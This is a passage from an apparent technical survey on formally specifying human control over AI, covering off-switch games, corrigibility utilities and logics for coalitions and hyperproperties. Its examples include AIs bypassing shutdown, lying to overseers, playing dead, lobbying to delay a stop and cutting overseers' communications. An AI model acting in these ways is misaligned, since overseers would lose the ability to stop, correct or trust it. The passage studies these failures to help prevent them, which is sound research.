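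In that game the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI may bypass the switch even when the human is perfectly rational and the two share the same payoff. In their main example, an AI has code for deleting files on the human's computer. Only the human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives both a payoff of 0.

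| Operating system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best reply is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the human can infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. The best joint plan therefore has the AI bypass the human half the time.

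Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always wait without doing worse if the human already knows everything the AI knows. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the AI wait less often. In a variant with three operating systems, the AI always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking when the human sees the full number. Letting the AI send a few more messages can also make it wait less often.

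Giving the AI enough distinct messages to report everything it has observed does work. If the AI could tell the human which type of code it had, the two could reach an average of 2, the highest possible, with the AI waiting every time. The reservoir AI can do this because its report has two possible values, enough to cover the dam's two conditions. These results all assume that asking the human carries no penalty and that there is only one round.

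### Five objectives in order of priority

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes waiting a goal in itself, so that the AI no longer has to find it useful. The AI has five separate objectives, called utility heads:

1. *Deference*: 1 if the AI waits for the human's decision, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty equal to the change in the AI's estimate of the probability that the switch works.
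3. *Truthfulness*: 1 if every message is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: an attainable utility penalty, calculated from the AI's beliefs about the state.
5. *The task*: the utility of the outcome, between −B and B.

The AI maximises the sum of these with weights α₁ to α₅, which must decrease and satisfy three further conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest nonzero penalty that the fourth objective can impose. For example, if B is 10 and c is 0.5, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 are enough.

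The paper's first theorem concerns a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, with messages added. Under every optimal policy, the AI waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and pursues the task only within those limits. The proof changes one feature of a policy at a time. With the weights above, an AI that waits instead of acting gains 146 from the first objective and loses at most 145 in total from the others (84 from truthfulness, 41 from impact and 20 from the task). Waiting therefore scores higher than acting, however useful acting would be and whatever the human knows.

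The theorem guarantees less about the switch than it seems to. Nayebi calls a switch functional if a stop command leads to a shutdown state. But he defines the shutdown states as all the states reached by a stop command or by the AI switching itself off. By this definition every switch is functional, including the one in Stop ignored, where the AI is still running after the command. The second objective is therefore always 0, and its weight, α₂, appears in none of the three conditions on the weights. The obvious repair is to define shutdown independently of the command, which again requires deciding which states count as "off". The theorem would then have to assume that the switch works.

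The third objective rules out the false reports in "Overseer misled", which none of the CTL formulas did, but it doesn't require the AI to volunteer information. An empty message counts as true, so an AI could say nothing about an unsound dam. Only the task objective, which has the lowest priority, would give it a reason to mention the problem.

Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit implies the other, using two examples. In the first, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. An AI that waits and tells the truth meets every condition of the theorem, yet the result is −2. In the second, acting is always worth slightly more than 0, so an AI that disables its switch and acts is beneficial but not corrigible. The reservoir example has similar cases. A truthful, obedient AI yields −0.1 a day if the human never commands a stop, while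 the self-halting AI, which obeys nobody, yields 0.9. Nayebi has to also assume Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution to guarantee a benefit.

A multi-round version makes every sub-agent inherit the five objectives and adds a measure of how much control people have lost. This version limits the probability of a violation even if the AI has learned its objectives imperfectly. However, the proof requires each safety margin to exceed everything the AI might gain in later rounds. The weights must also decrease, and together these assumptions require the AI to value each round less than a ninth as much as the one before. The paper suggests clipping the rewards of AIs that look further ahead. It also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break these rules.

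### Small changes of setting

Gunter and colleagues ask whether an AI that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting would behave the same way in a similar one. The answer matters for any proof that applies only to a model. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the AI cannot leave.

Their first result covers AIs that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the optimum reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. In any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it does not "play dead". The similarity measure compares the rewards and transition probabilities of the two settings.

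Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but that the AI can leave. Adding such a state can change the setting by an arbitrarily small amount and still produce an AI that never shuts down. The dangerous difference may therefore be too small to notice in testing.

The second result is meant for systems such as language models, whose policy is fixed and whose behavior changes only gradually as the input changes. It limits how far the probability of shutdown can fall when inputs in deployment differ slightly from those in testing.

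Both results are theorems about idealised agents, and Gunter and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that anyone will build a nearly optimal agent for real-world goals. The results also barely address human commands. The property that remains is close to AF off, since it requires the AI to shut down eventually but not when someone asks. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could resist shutdown for a while, or influence the decision to shut it down, and still satisfy the property.

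### How much control a working stop command gives

The reservoir lets us put a value on the stop command. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, with a day off worth 0, and the human uses whatever they have as well as possible.

| What the human has | Value per day, dam unsound on 10% of days | Value per day, dam unsound on 1% of days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither a working stop command nor a true report | −0.1 | 0.89 |
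| A working stop command only | 0 | 0.89 |
| A true report only | −0.1 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.99 |

With a stop command but no information, the human does best at 10% by stopping the AI every day, which is no better than having no AI. At 1%, they would never use the command. The exact figures depend on the payoffs, but in both columns nearly all of the command's value comes from knowing when to give it.

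An AI can also obey a stop command perfectly and still work to delay it. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory, where people will eventually press a button to end the production of petrol cars. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car it builds before the press, −2 for each one after it, and 1 for each electric car at any time. It always switches to electric cars once people press the button. But it can also build 9 petrol cars in a step instead of 10 and use the difference to lobby for a later press. This lowers its reward by 2, while each step of delay adds 10, so it lobbies. In the simulations where lobbying was most effective, people never pressed the button during the factory's life. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 removed the incentive, and raising it further made the agent lobby for an earlier press instead. Holtman's proposed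 safety layer calculates the reward needed to remove the incentive at the moment of the press, and he proves that it works in a large class of simulated worlds, though not in hostile ones.

A stop command also lets people refuse an AI's actions but not direct them. An AI could satisfy every formula in this section by halting whenever the human asks and otherwise keeping the water high, whatever level people want. Stopping it leaves the water where it was, so a city that needs low water cannot get it by any sequence of commands. Of the three abilities in the EU code's definition (to direct, modify or shut down a model), the city has only the last.

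AG(stop → off) is still a good minimum requirement because it takes so little to check. It contains no utilities, list of goals or model of what people believe, and a system that fails it has escaped human control in at least one clear respect. But the formula doesn't specify who gives the stop command, so it would hold just as well if only one official could stop the system.

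## Coalition and strategy logics for control held by groups

Computation tree logic cannot specify who gives a stop command, because its letters A and E refer only to paths. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, replaced the two letters with a symbol for groups. In their logic, ATL, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means that a group C, called a *coalition*, has a joint strategy that guarantees a result whatever everyone else does.

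### A game against everyone else

ATL describes the world as a *concurrent game*. In each state, every player picks an available move, and the combination of moves determines the next state. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F off is true if the players in C have a joint strategy that guarantees the system will be off at some point, even if the remaining players see C's moves in each state before choosing their own and try to prevent this.

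E and A are the two extreme cases, since E is the coalition of all players and A is the empty coalition, which has to get its result without doing anything. EF off is therefore weak, because it is true if the AI could be off with everyone's cooperation, including the AI's. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility", as opposed to the "adversarial possibility" that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ expresses. In their example, the engineers of a computer with many processors wanted to be sure that no processor was permanently locked out of a memory cell. The engineers' CTL formula required only that a path to the cell always exist, which could be true even if a processor got access only when the others let it.

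The players in the reservoir model are the human, the AI and chance, which decides whether the dam is sound. To show who moves when, we can add a state for each morning, after the report and before the command. The evening states stay as they were. The states from which the human can force "off" then come from working backwards:

1. Start with the states where "off" is true.
2. Add every state where the human has a move that leads into the set whatever the others do. This adds the mornings in Responsive, Overseer misled and Shutdown costly, when the human can command a stop.
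3. Repeat until nothing changes. The next pass adds the evenings in Overseer misled and Shutdown costly, because the AI can only switch itself off there or go on to a morning that is already in the set. The pass after that adds nothing.

The states from which a coalition can keep a condition true forever form the discriminating kernel again, for a world with finitely many states.

Sometimes neither side has a winning strategy. Suppose a machine has two off switches and the AI can guard one of them each day. The human and the AI choose their switches at the same time. Whichever switch the human chooses, the AI might be guarding it, so ⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off is false. But the AI has no strategy that is sure to stop the human either. A human who chose by tossing a coin every morning would almost certainly succeed within a few weeks, but ATL strategies don't include coin tosses. ATL is therefore a cautious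 measure of ability, which is probably the right bias for a safety specification.

### Control now and control kept

A person who can stop the AI now has control now. They keep control if ⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off holds in every reachable state, which is written AG⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off.

| Situation | EF off | ⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off, in the morning | AG⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | Holds | Holds | Fails |
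| Stop ignored | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Overseer misled | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Shutdown costly | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Commands ignored | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The last column matches the earlier results for AG(stop → AF off), and Responsive fails because of what the AI could do overnight. But the new formula doesn't mention any particular command, so cutting the power cable would also count if the model included that action for the human.

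An ability proved in this way is also more durable than a mere possibility. Alur and colleagues point out that if a player can force a result against an environment that is free to do anything, the player can still force it after the system becomes part of a larger one. New AI systems could arrive without invalidating the proof, as long as they act only in ways the model already allowed the environment to act.

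"Kept" also has weaker readings. The formula ⟨⟨Human⟩⟩G⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off requires only that people can keep the ability if they act wisely, and ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off requires only that the AI have no sure way of taking it from them. Nested formulas like these describe what Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, call an agent's ability to endow or deprive another agent of ability. An AI that could disable the switch as soon as one careless employee opened an email would satisfy both weaker versions, provided the employee counts as part of "Human". AG rules that AI out, but it also fails if a city could ever vote to give up its off switch, so whoever writes the specification would have to add any exceptions they wanted.

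### A board of three

Suppose a board of three people oversees the AI, and the AI halts if at least two of them vote to stop it. Any two members can halt the AI together, but none can do so alone. Member 1 then seizes the only key to the room with the stop button, and from then on the AI halts exactly when member 1 wants it to. The last column shows a different case, where the vote still works but member 1 has secretly made a second stop button.

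| Coalition | Majority vote | Member 1 has the only key | Member 1 has a second button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | No |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row never changes because a larger group can do whatever its members can, and the extra people need not contribute. So ⟨⟨1, 2, 3⟩⟩F off stays true after the seizure, and ⟨⟨Humanity⟩⟩F off would be true even if one dictator held the only off switch in the world. Counting the coalitions that can stop the AI doesn't reveal the seizure either, since there are four both before and after it.

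The remedy is to name the coalitions that must have the ability and those that must not. For the board, the following must hold in every reachable state:

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F off ∧ ⟨⟨1, 3⟩⟩F off ∧ ⟨⟨2, 3⟩⟩F off ∧ ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩F off ∧ ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩F off ∧ ¬⟨⟨3⟩⟩F off

The first half detects the stolen key, because members 2 and 3 have lost their ability, but only the second half detects the second button. Computer security already uses both kinds of condition. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) observe in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* that a system's purpose can usually be expressed as the ability of authorised users to reach their goals, and much of its security as the inability of unauthorised users to compromise it.

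The first half also limits the AI, because if members 2 and 3 can force a stop, member 1 and the AI together cannot prevent one. Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023), in *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, study conspirators of this kind in a network of AI modules that train their own models and pass them round a ring. A module merges an incoming model with its own if the incoming model's quality seems high enough. In one attack, a compromised module misreports the quality of the models it sends. They ask whether it can keep the quality of all the others below a given level even if the others work together against it, and propose checking how many honest modules are enough to prevent an attack.

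The list of coalitions to check becomes very long for a large body. It needs to include only the smallest coalitions that must have the ability and the largest that must not have it, since the rest follow from these. For a majority vote, that is still 252 coalitions among nine people and about 4 × 10²⁹ among 101. If the rules treat everyone alike, checking one coalition of each size is enough. However, a key held by one person would break that symmetry, so a verifier would have to prove that the symmetry lasts.

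Someone also has to decide which coalitions belong on each half of the list. One could argue that every member should have an emergency button, which the formula above forbids. A lone member who can *stop* the AI mostly threatens the city's water supply, while one who can keep it running against everybody else's wishes is closer to a dictator. The second danger calls for a different condition, ¬⟨⟨1, AI⟩⟩G¬off, which the majority vote and the second button satisfy and the stolen key does not. This choice is about how to distribute power, and logic cannot settle it. (Heitzig and Potham's aggregate of individual power makes a similar choice with its parameter for inequality.)

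### What the group can see

Basic ATL, like the usual viability kernel, lets strategies depend on the complete state. In Overseer misled, the human therefore counts as able to stop the AI on exactly the unsound days.

With imperfect information, a strategy must prescribe the same move in any two situations that look the same to the person using it. In Overseer misled, every morning looks the same to the human. A strategy that commands a stop is wrong on sound days, and one that commands anything else is wrong on unsound days. Remembering past reports doesn't help, since they were all the same.

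| Situation | Can halt the AI today | Can have it off exactly when the dam is unsound, if the human sees the dam | The same, if the human sees only the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer misled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shutdown costly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop ignored | No | No | No |
| Commands ignored | No | No | No |

The last column gives the right answer for Overseer misled, and would do so even if the dam were unsound only once in a thousand years. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition allowed the lie when the danger was rare enough. But an honest AI that misjudged the dam once in a thousand years would get the same "No" as the liar. The column's answers also depend on a well-chosen goal. The specification has to include "off exactly when unsound", and Shutdown costly passes because the goal leaves out the city's water.

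Researchers disagree about whether such a goal makes sense. Alur and colleagues allow a formula to give a player a task only if the player can observe every condition in it. Otherwise, they argue, the player couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. Under their rule, nobody could write this goal even for Responsive, where the human never sees the dam. Mikulski and colleagues restrict what a strategy may depend on, but not what the goal may refer to. Their approach suits oversight better, because people rely on reports for things they can't see.

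Mikulski and colleagues require a strategy to work only from the actual state of the world, even if the human doesn't know which state that is. "Stop when the report says unsound" therefore passes in Responsive, although a human who hears "sound" on the first morning cannot rule out Overseer misled. A stricter definition could require the strategy to work from *every* starting state the human cannot rule out. The human in Responsive would then also fail, until they had some independent check on the report. This describes the human's position fairly, since they are safe only because the AI happens to be honest, though it seems harsh on an honest AI.

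Groups have an extra difficulty, because each member may see something different. Suppose the dam is in danger when exactly one of its two gates is open. Member 1 of the board can see one gate, member 2 can see the other, and member 3 sees neither. If they can talk, they can easily stop the AI whenever it is necessary and only then. If they can't, no set of voting rules achieves this:

- If member 3 always votes to stop, one more vote is enough. Members 1 and 2 must then never vote to stop when both gates are open or when both are closed, so they never vote to stop at all.
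- If member 3 never votes to stop, members 1 and 2 must both do so whenever one gate is open. That commits each of them to voting for a stop whatever they see, and the AI is always off.

An AI that cut the telephone lines between the members would take this ability away from the board while every vote still counted. A specification for a group therefore has to cover its communications. (In general, no algorithm can decide what such a group can achieve if its members see different things and may remember everything.)

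### Strategies with names

In ATL, strategies stay in the background. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ says that one exists, and the next ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ in the formula forgets it. *Strategy logic* gives strategies names. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning about Strategies*, write ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ for "there is a strategy x", y for "for every strategy y", and (a, x) for "agent a follows x". The human's ability to stop the AI becomes

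⟨⟨x⟩⟩y(Human, x)(AI, y) F off.

The main gain for human control is being able to ask about the policy an AI actually follows. If we drop the quantifier on y and let y stand for that policy, the formula means that the human can stop this particular AI. In Responsive, for example, an AI whose policy is to leave the situation alone never disables the stop command. With y set to that policy, the human can stop the AI from any state it reaches, even though AG⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off fails in Responsive.

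ATL offers no good substitute. The formula ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off fails in Responsive even though the AI has a harmless policy there, under which people always keep the ability to turn it off. It fails because the inner ⟨⟨Human⟩⟩ allows for anything the AI might do, including abandoning that policy. Strategy logic can hold one AI policy fixed while checking the whole list of coalitions for the board, which is what a designer looking for an acceptable policy would need.

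⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off requires a correct model of what the AI can do, but no trust in the AI. A formula about the AI's actual policy guarantees its result only while the AI follows that policy, and someone has to know what the policy is. If developers retrained the AI every few months, the formula would need a new proof each time.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. ⟨⟨x⟩⟩y means that one human strategy works against every AI strategy, while y⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means that the human can choose a strategy after learning the AI's. In the example with two off switches, only the second is true, because a human who knew which switch the AI would guard could use the other. Even when both switches work, people's control can therefore depend on whether they can predict the AI.

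Strategy logic can also require several people to follow the same strategy, by binding them all to one variable. Mogavero and colleagues give the example of two agents who share a strategy to avoid a failure. Shared strategies are useful for crowds because a million people can all learn a rule like "when the siren sounds, unplug the machine", whereas nobody could give each of them a different instruction. Checking the full logic takes far more computation than checking ATL, though a fragment with one goal at a time is more manageable.

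### Giving control away and taking it back

Control is often transferred by agreement, as when a city puts an AI in charge of its gates. *On the Dynamics of Delegation, Cooperation, and Control* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge) introduced a logic for such transfers, and *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) developed it further. In this logic, the world consists of variables that are true or false, and each variable belongs to exactly one agent, who can set it at will. A coalition can bring about whatever its members' variables allow.

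An agent *controls* a statement if they can make it true and can also make it false. The second condition is a useful addition to ATL. If unsound days keep recurring, the self-halting reservoir AI is bound to be off eventually, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F off is true for every coalition C, even the empty one. Under the two-sided definition, nobody controls F off, because nobody can make it false.

The logic also adds transfers, in which agent i gives variable p to agent j. Only the owner can give a variable away, and its value stays the same until the new owner changes it. On the board, each member owns one vote. Suppose member 2 gives their vote to member 1 before a long holiday. Member 1 can now stop the AI alone, and members 2 and 3 can no longer stop it together, just as if member 1 had seized the key. In the basic logic, member 2 gets the vote back only if member 1 returns it.

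People who delegate a choice usually keep some power over it. Van der Hoek and colleagues note that we might let someone choose on our behalf without wanting them to pass that power on. They sketch a version that separates *first-order control*, the power to set a variable, from *second-order control*, the power to decide who sets it. If member 2 keeps second-order control of the vote, they can take it back at any time, so members 2 and 3 can still stop the AI, in two steps instead of one. Similarly, a city that lets an AI decide when to halt has delegated that decision if it can reassign it, and has lost control of it otherwise. The measures covered so far distinguish delegation from loss of control less directly.

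Revoking a delegation and seizing power are the same operation in this version, because whoever has second-order control of a variable can take it from its current owner without the owner's consent. Someone with second-order control of all three votes could take them all, so the list of coalitions has to cover second-order control as well. The sketch keeps second-order control fixed but suggests adding further levels, each of which governs transfers at the level below. A finite hierarchy always has a top level, and the modeller must assume who holds it.

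Control can also pass between agents indefinitely without any loss. In one of their examples, a server and two clients share two variables. The server always controls one variable, and the client that owns the other controls that one. However many times they swap, the server can still prevent both variables from being true, and the clients together can still make at least one of them true. A town that rotates its officials, or moves routine decisions back and forth between people and software, is in a similar position as long as the right coalitions keep their abilities throughout.

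The logic assumes that owners can always set their variables as they choose, so a broken switch has to be modelled as a change of owner. It also lets all the agents together bring about any consistent state of affairs, which its developers admit is more power than agents have in many real systems. It doesn't represent owners who don't know what they own. *Knowledge and Control*, by van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge, extends the approach to agents with incomplete information about their society. This would cover a town that has the legal right to revoke an AI's authority but no longer knows which office holds that right.

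### From a winning strategy to a public that uses it

In all these logics, control means that a strategy exists, but a strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose an AI halts when somebody enters a 12-digit code that only the AI knows. "Enter the right code" is a winning strategy, so ⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off is true. It remains true with imperfect information if the strategy only has to work from the actual state, because entering a particular number requires no observation. The formula is correctly false under the stricter version, which requires the strategy to work from every state the human cannot rule out, because no single number works in all of them.

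Even a strategy people know about may be too complicated to follow. *Natural* strategies address this problem. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural strategy as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent takes the action from the first rule whose condition is true. The complexity of a strategy is the total size of its conditions, and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ with a bound k means that coalition C can win with strategies whose complexities add up to at most k.

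In the reservoir example, the human's policy needs three rules: stop if the report is "unsound", otherwise command low if the city needs low water, otherwise command high. Its complexity is 3 if we count one symbol for each condition, including the "always" of the last rule. Stopping the AI every day has a complexity of 1. A specification could require that people be able to stop the AI on the right days with k = 3, which would exclude an AI whose reports took a 40-page manual to decode.

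The bound has two faults as a measure of what a public can do. It counts conditions but not the difficulty of finding the right action, so entering the secret code also has a complexity of 1. It also sums complexity over the coalition, so a million people who each follow a one-line rule would need k to be at least a million, even though the rule is equally easy for each of them. Limits per person, or a single shared strategy as in strategy logic, would describe a crowd better.

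A language model could help people search for strategies. Aruta and colleagues had one propose natural strategies and accepted only those that a model checker confirmed. The system was 92% accurate on their 4,211 problems, though the examples were small, with at most 50 states and coalitions of up to 11 agents. The checker rejects strategies that don't work, but it doesn't prevent the language model from withholding one that does. Relying on an AI to find the strategies for stopping that same AI would therefore be unwise.

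Coordination is harder still, because ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ requires only that a joint strategy exist, as though a single planner could assign each member's part. Suppose 1,000 people can stop an AI if at least 600 of them gather at the same one of its two data centres. ⟨⟨Public⟩⟩F off is true because everyone could go to the same data centre, and each person's part is simple. But if they cannot communicate and each picks a data centre at random, the chance that 600 or more choose the same one is below one in a billion. Some may also stay at home and leave the risk to others. The logic does not represent this because it assumes that members of a coalition want the same thing.

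A partial remedy is to require that smaller groups be able to stop the AI. If any 50 of the 1,000 people could stop it, the public could do so despite poor communication and widespread apathy. But any 50 could also stop it against the wishes of the other 950.

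## States, histories and sets of histories

The truth of a formula such as ⟨⟨Public⟩⟩F off depends on many possible courses of events, most of which never happen, while a record of what people and machines did contains only one. It is therefore unclear whether control is a property of a state, a history or something larger, such as a set of histories. The answer determines what a verifier has to examine.

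### What one history can show

One day's readings could not distinguish the five reservoir situations, and a longer record may not either. If the human commands high water every day for a week, the situations Responsive and Commands ignored produce the same history apart from the name of the situation, so no condition on a single history can classify both correctly.

If the human asked for low water one week and got high water, the history would show that this was Commands ignored. So a history can reveal a loss of control, but only if people ask for something they don't get.

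*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set T of all the traces it can produce. A *trace property* is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A system that satisfies a trace property therefore still satisfies it after traces are removed. But removing traces can remove human influence. If we keep only the traces of Responsive in which the human always commands high water, the level never varies in the traces that remain. So "People have some influence over the water level" is not a trace property.

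"Whenever the human commands low or high, the water goes to that level" is a trace property that holds in Responsive and fails in Commands ignored, but only if the model lets the human give any command on any day. If the human only ever commands high water, the property holds in both. The freedom to give any command is not a trace property, because deleting traces can remove it, so obedience is not a counterexample. The branching-time formula AG(stop → off) relies on the same freedom.

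### Safety and liveness

Trace properties come in two basic kinds, which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined formally. A *safety* property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a trace violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. A *liveness* property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and every finite history has a continuation that satisfies it. In symbols, where α is a finite history, β an infinite continuation and σ[..i] the first i states of a trace σ:

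- P is a safety property if, for every σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ[..i]β ∉ P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the AI keeps running until someone commands a stop, and someone eventually does" combines the two.

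"The AI never runs while the dam is unsound" is a safety property, so a single day of running with an unsound dam proves a violation. "Every stop command eventually leads to a halt" is a liveness property, so an observer can't prove a violation even after the AI has ignored a stop command for a year, because it might still halt later. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, which is another reason to include one.

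### Noninterference

Clarkson and Schneider define a *hyperproperty* as a set of acceptable systems instead of a set of acceptable traces. One of their examples is a limit on the mean response time over all of a system's executions. If people required an AI to halt within an hour on average, one slow halt would not show a violation, since enough fast halts in other executions could keep the average within the limit.

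Their main example is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982 for computer security. It holds between two parties if changing one party's inputs never changes what the other observes. A military computer with this property cannot leak high-clearance users' commands to low-clearance users.

For human control, the first party is the people giving commands, and the outcome replaces what the second party observes. If noninterference holds, nothing people do affects the outcome, so they have lost all control over it and their empowerment is zero. This argument adapts the security definition. Clarkson and Schneider write about secrecy and the performance of computer systems, and do not apply noninterference to people overseeing an AI.

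One can also choose narrower inputs and outcomes. In the table, "No" means that noninterference holds. The outcome is the same as in the empowerment calculation, and the AI does not intervene.

| Situation | Commands affect the day's outcome | Commands affect whether the AI runs | The dam's condition affects what the human sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop ignored | Yes | No | Yes |
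| Overseer misled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shutdown costly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commands ignored | No | No | Yes |

The last column covers influence in the opposite direction, from the world to the overseer. An overseer needs commands that affect the world and observations that the world affects, and the lying AI stops the world from affecting the observations. Unlike the verdict for vigilance, the verdict on Overseer misled doesn't depend on how often the dam is unsound.

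Like empowerment, noninterference ignores whether an effect is good, intended or important, so the Shutdown costly case passes. Control therefore requires noninterference to fail, but that failure is far from sufficient. The result also depends on whose inputs vary. If an AI obeys only one official, noninterference holds for everyone else, because their inputs don't affect the outcome.

### Formulas that compare histories

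As Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, explain, standard temporal logics can refer to only one path at a time. Their logic HyperLTL gives names to several traces and compares them. It can express *generalized noninterference*, which allows for outcomes that also depend on chance or on the AI's choices:

∀t. ∀t′. ∃t″. G(command_t = command_t″) ∧ G(runs_t′ = runs_t″)

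If for any two traces there is a third with the commands of the first and the AI's pattern of running and halting from the second, then no sequence of commands rules out any such pattern.

The formula correctly classifies the self-halting AI, which ignores stop commands and halts whenever the dam is unsound. Any pattern of commands can occur with any pattern of halts, so the human has no influence over when the AI halts. But the model must again include every possible command, because stop commands and halts always coincide under the human's usual policy. Security researchers have met the same problem. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* distinguishes a flow of information from mere sharing, and calls the treatment of causal factors "very tricky".

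Generalized noninterference can also give the wrong result. In the machine with two off switches, the AI guards one switch each day while the human presses one. For any sequence of presses, there is a trace in which the AI guesses right every day and never halts. For each day, there is also a trace in which it first guesses wrong on that day. The formula is therefore true, which suggests that the human has no influence, even though the AI can't rely on guessing right.

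Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *HyperATL*, describe a similar fault in a program that must choose between two subprograms. One leaks a secret if the next input is odd, the other if it is even. Generalized noninterference holds because the formula can pick a trace after all the inputs are known, whereas the real program must choose before it sees the next one. Their logic, HyperATL\*, combines named traces with the coalitions of alternating-time logic. Applied to the AI, their stricter condition becomes

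∀t. ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩t′. G(runs_t = runs_t′)

For every trace t, the AI must have a strategy that reproduces t's pattern of running and halting, whatever the human does. With the two switches this is false, because the AI has no strategy that guarantees it keeps running. In the reservoir, chance would have to be included in the AI's coalition, because chance determines when the dam is unsound. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) introduces a later extension that can compare groups. For example, it can express the requirement that the public be able to stop an AI as soon as its developer can.

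A hyperproperty that engineers prove for a rough model may no longer hold once they fill in the details. Filling in details removes traces, which can invalidate a hyperproperty but never a trace property. Suppose that, in the rough model, asking for low water always produces low water, while asking for high water may produce either. People have some influence because they can rule out high water. But the rough model also permits an AI that supplies low water whatever people ask for, which leaves them no influence. Engineers therefore have to repeat a proof of control for the final design.

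### Labels computed from the model

A verifier can still treat control as a state predicate. For each state s, let T(s) be the set of traces that can start there. For any hyperproperty H, we can label s as "in control" if T(s) belongs to H, and then check that the system never enters an unlabelled state. We can label the states from which the human can force "off" in much the same way, but computing that label also requires knowing who makes each move. Clarkson and Schneider observe that a branching-time predicate works this way, since it describes a state together with all the futures that could follow it.

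Such a label applies to a state in a particular model. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) uses the standard notation M, q ⊨ φ, which means that φ is true at state q of model M. On a Responsive evening, for example, the requirement that the human keep the ability to stop the AI fails in the original model. It holds at the same state if we add a lock that protects the stop command overnight, or fix the AI's policy as "leave the situation alone". A complete claim about control therefore includes a state, a model and often an AI policy.

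The lock and the AI's program are physical facts too, so a sufficiently detailed state would include them. Given fixed laws of nature, such a state would probably determine whether people are in control. But to find out which states leave people in control, someone would still have to work out what would follow from commands that nobody gave. A list of present readings therefore does not define control, but a state predicate can still capture it, since a model can sort its own states into those where people have control and those where they don't.

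### What memory can and cannot add

Some conditions on histories can be rewritten as conditions on states if each state records enough about the past. For example, "the AI has never left a stop command unanswered for more than seven days" is a condition on histories. If each state includes the number of days since the oldest unanswered command, the verifier only has to check that this number never exceeds seven. Any safety property can be rewritten this way. In the worst case each state has to contain the whole history so far, but often a few variables are enough. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) characterises safety and liveness properties by the automata that specify them, and the states of such an automaton can serve as the record of the past.

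An AI's policy may need memory as well. An AI that ignores every third stop command looks obedient in a model whose states don't include a count of the commands. Tabatabaei and Jamroga's logic assumes that the states already contain whatever the agents remember.

Memory helps less with liveness. A variable can record that a stop command has not yet been answered, but none of its values can show that the command will never be answered.

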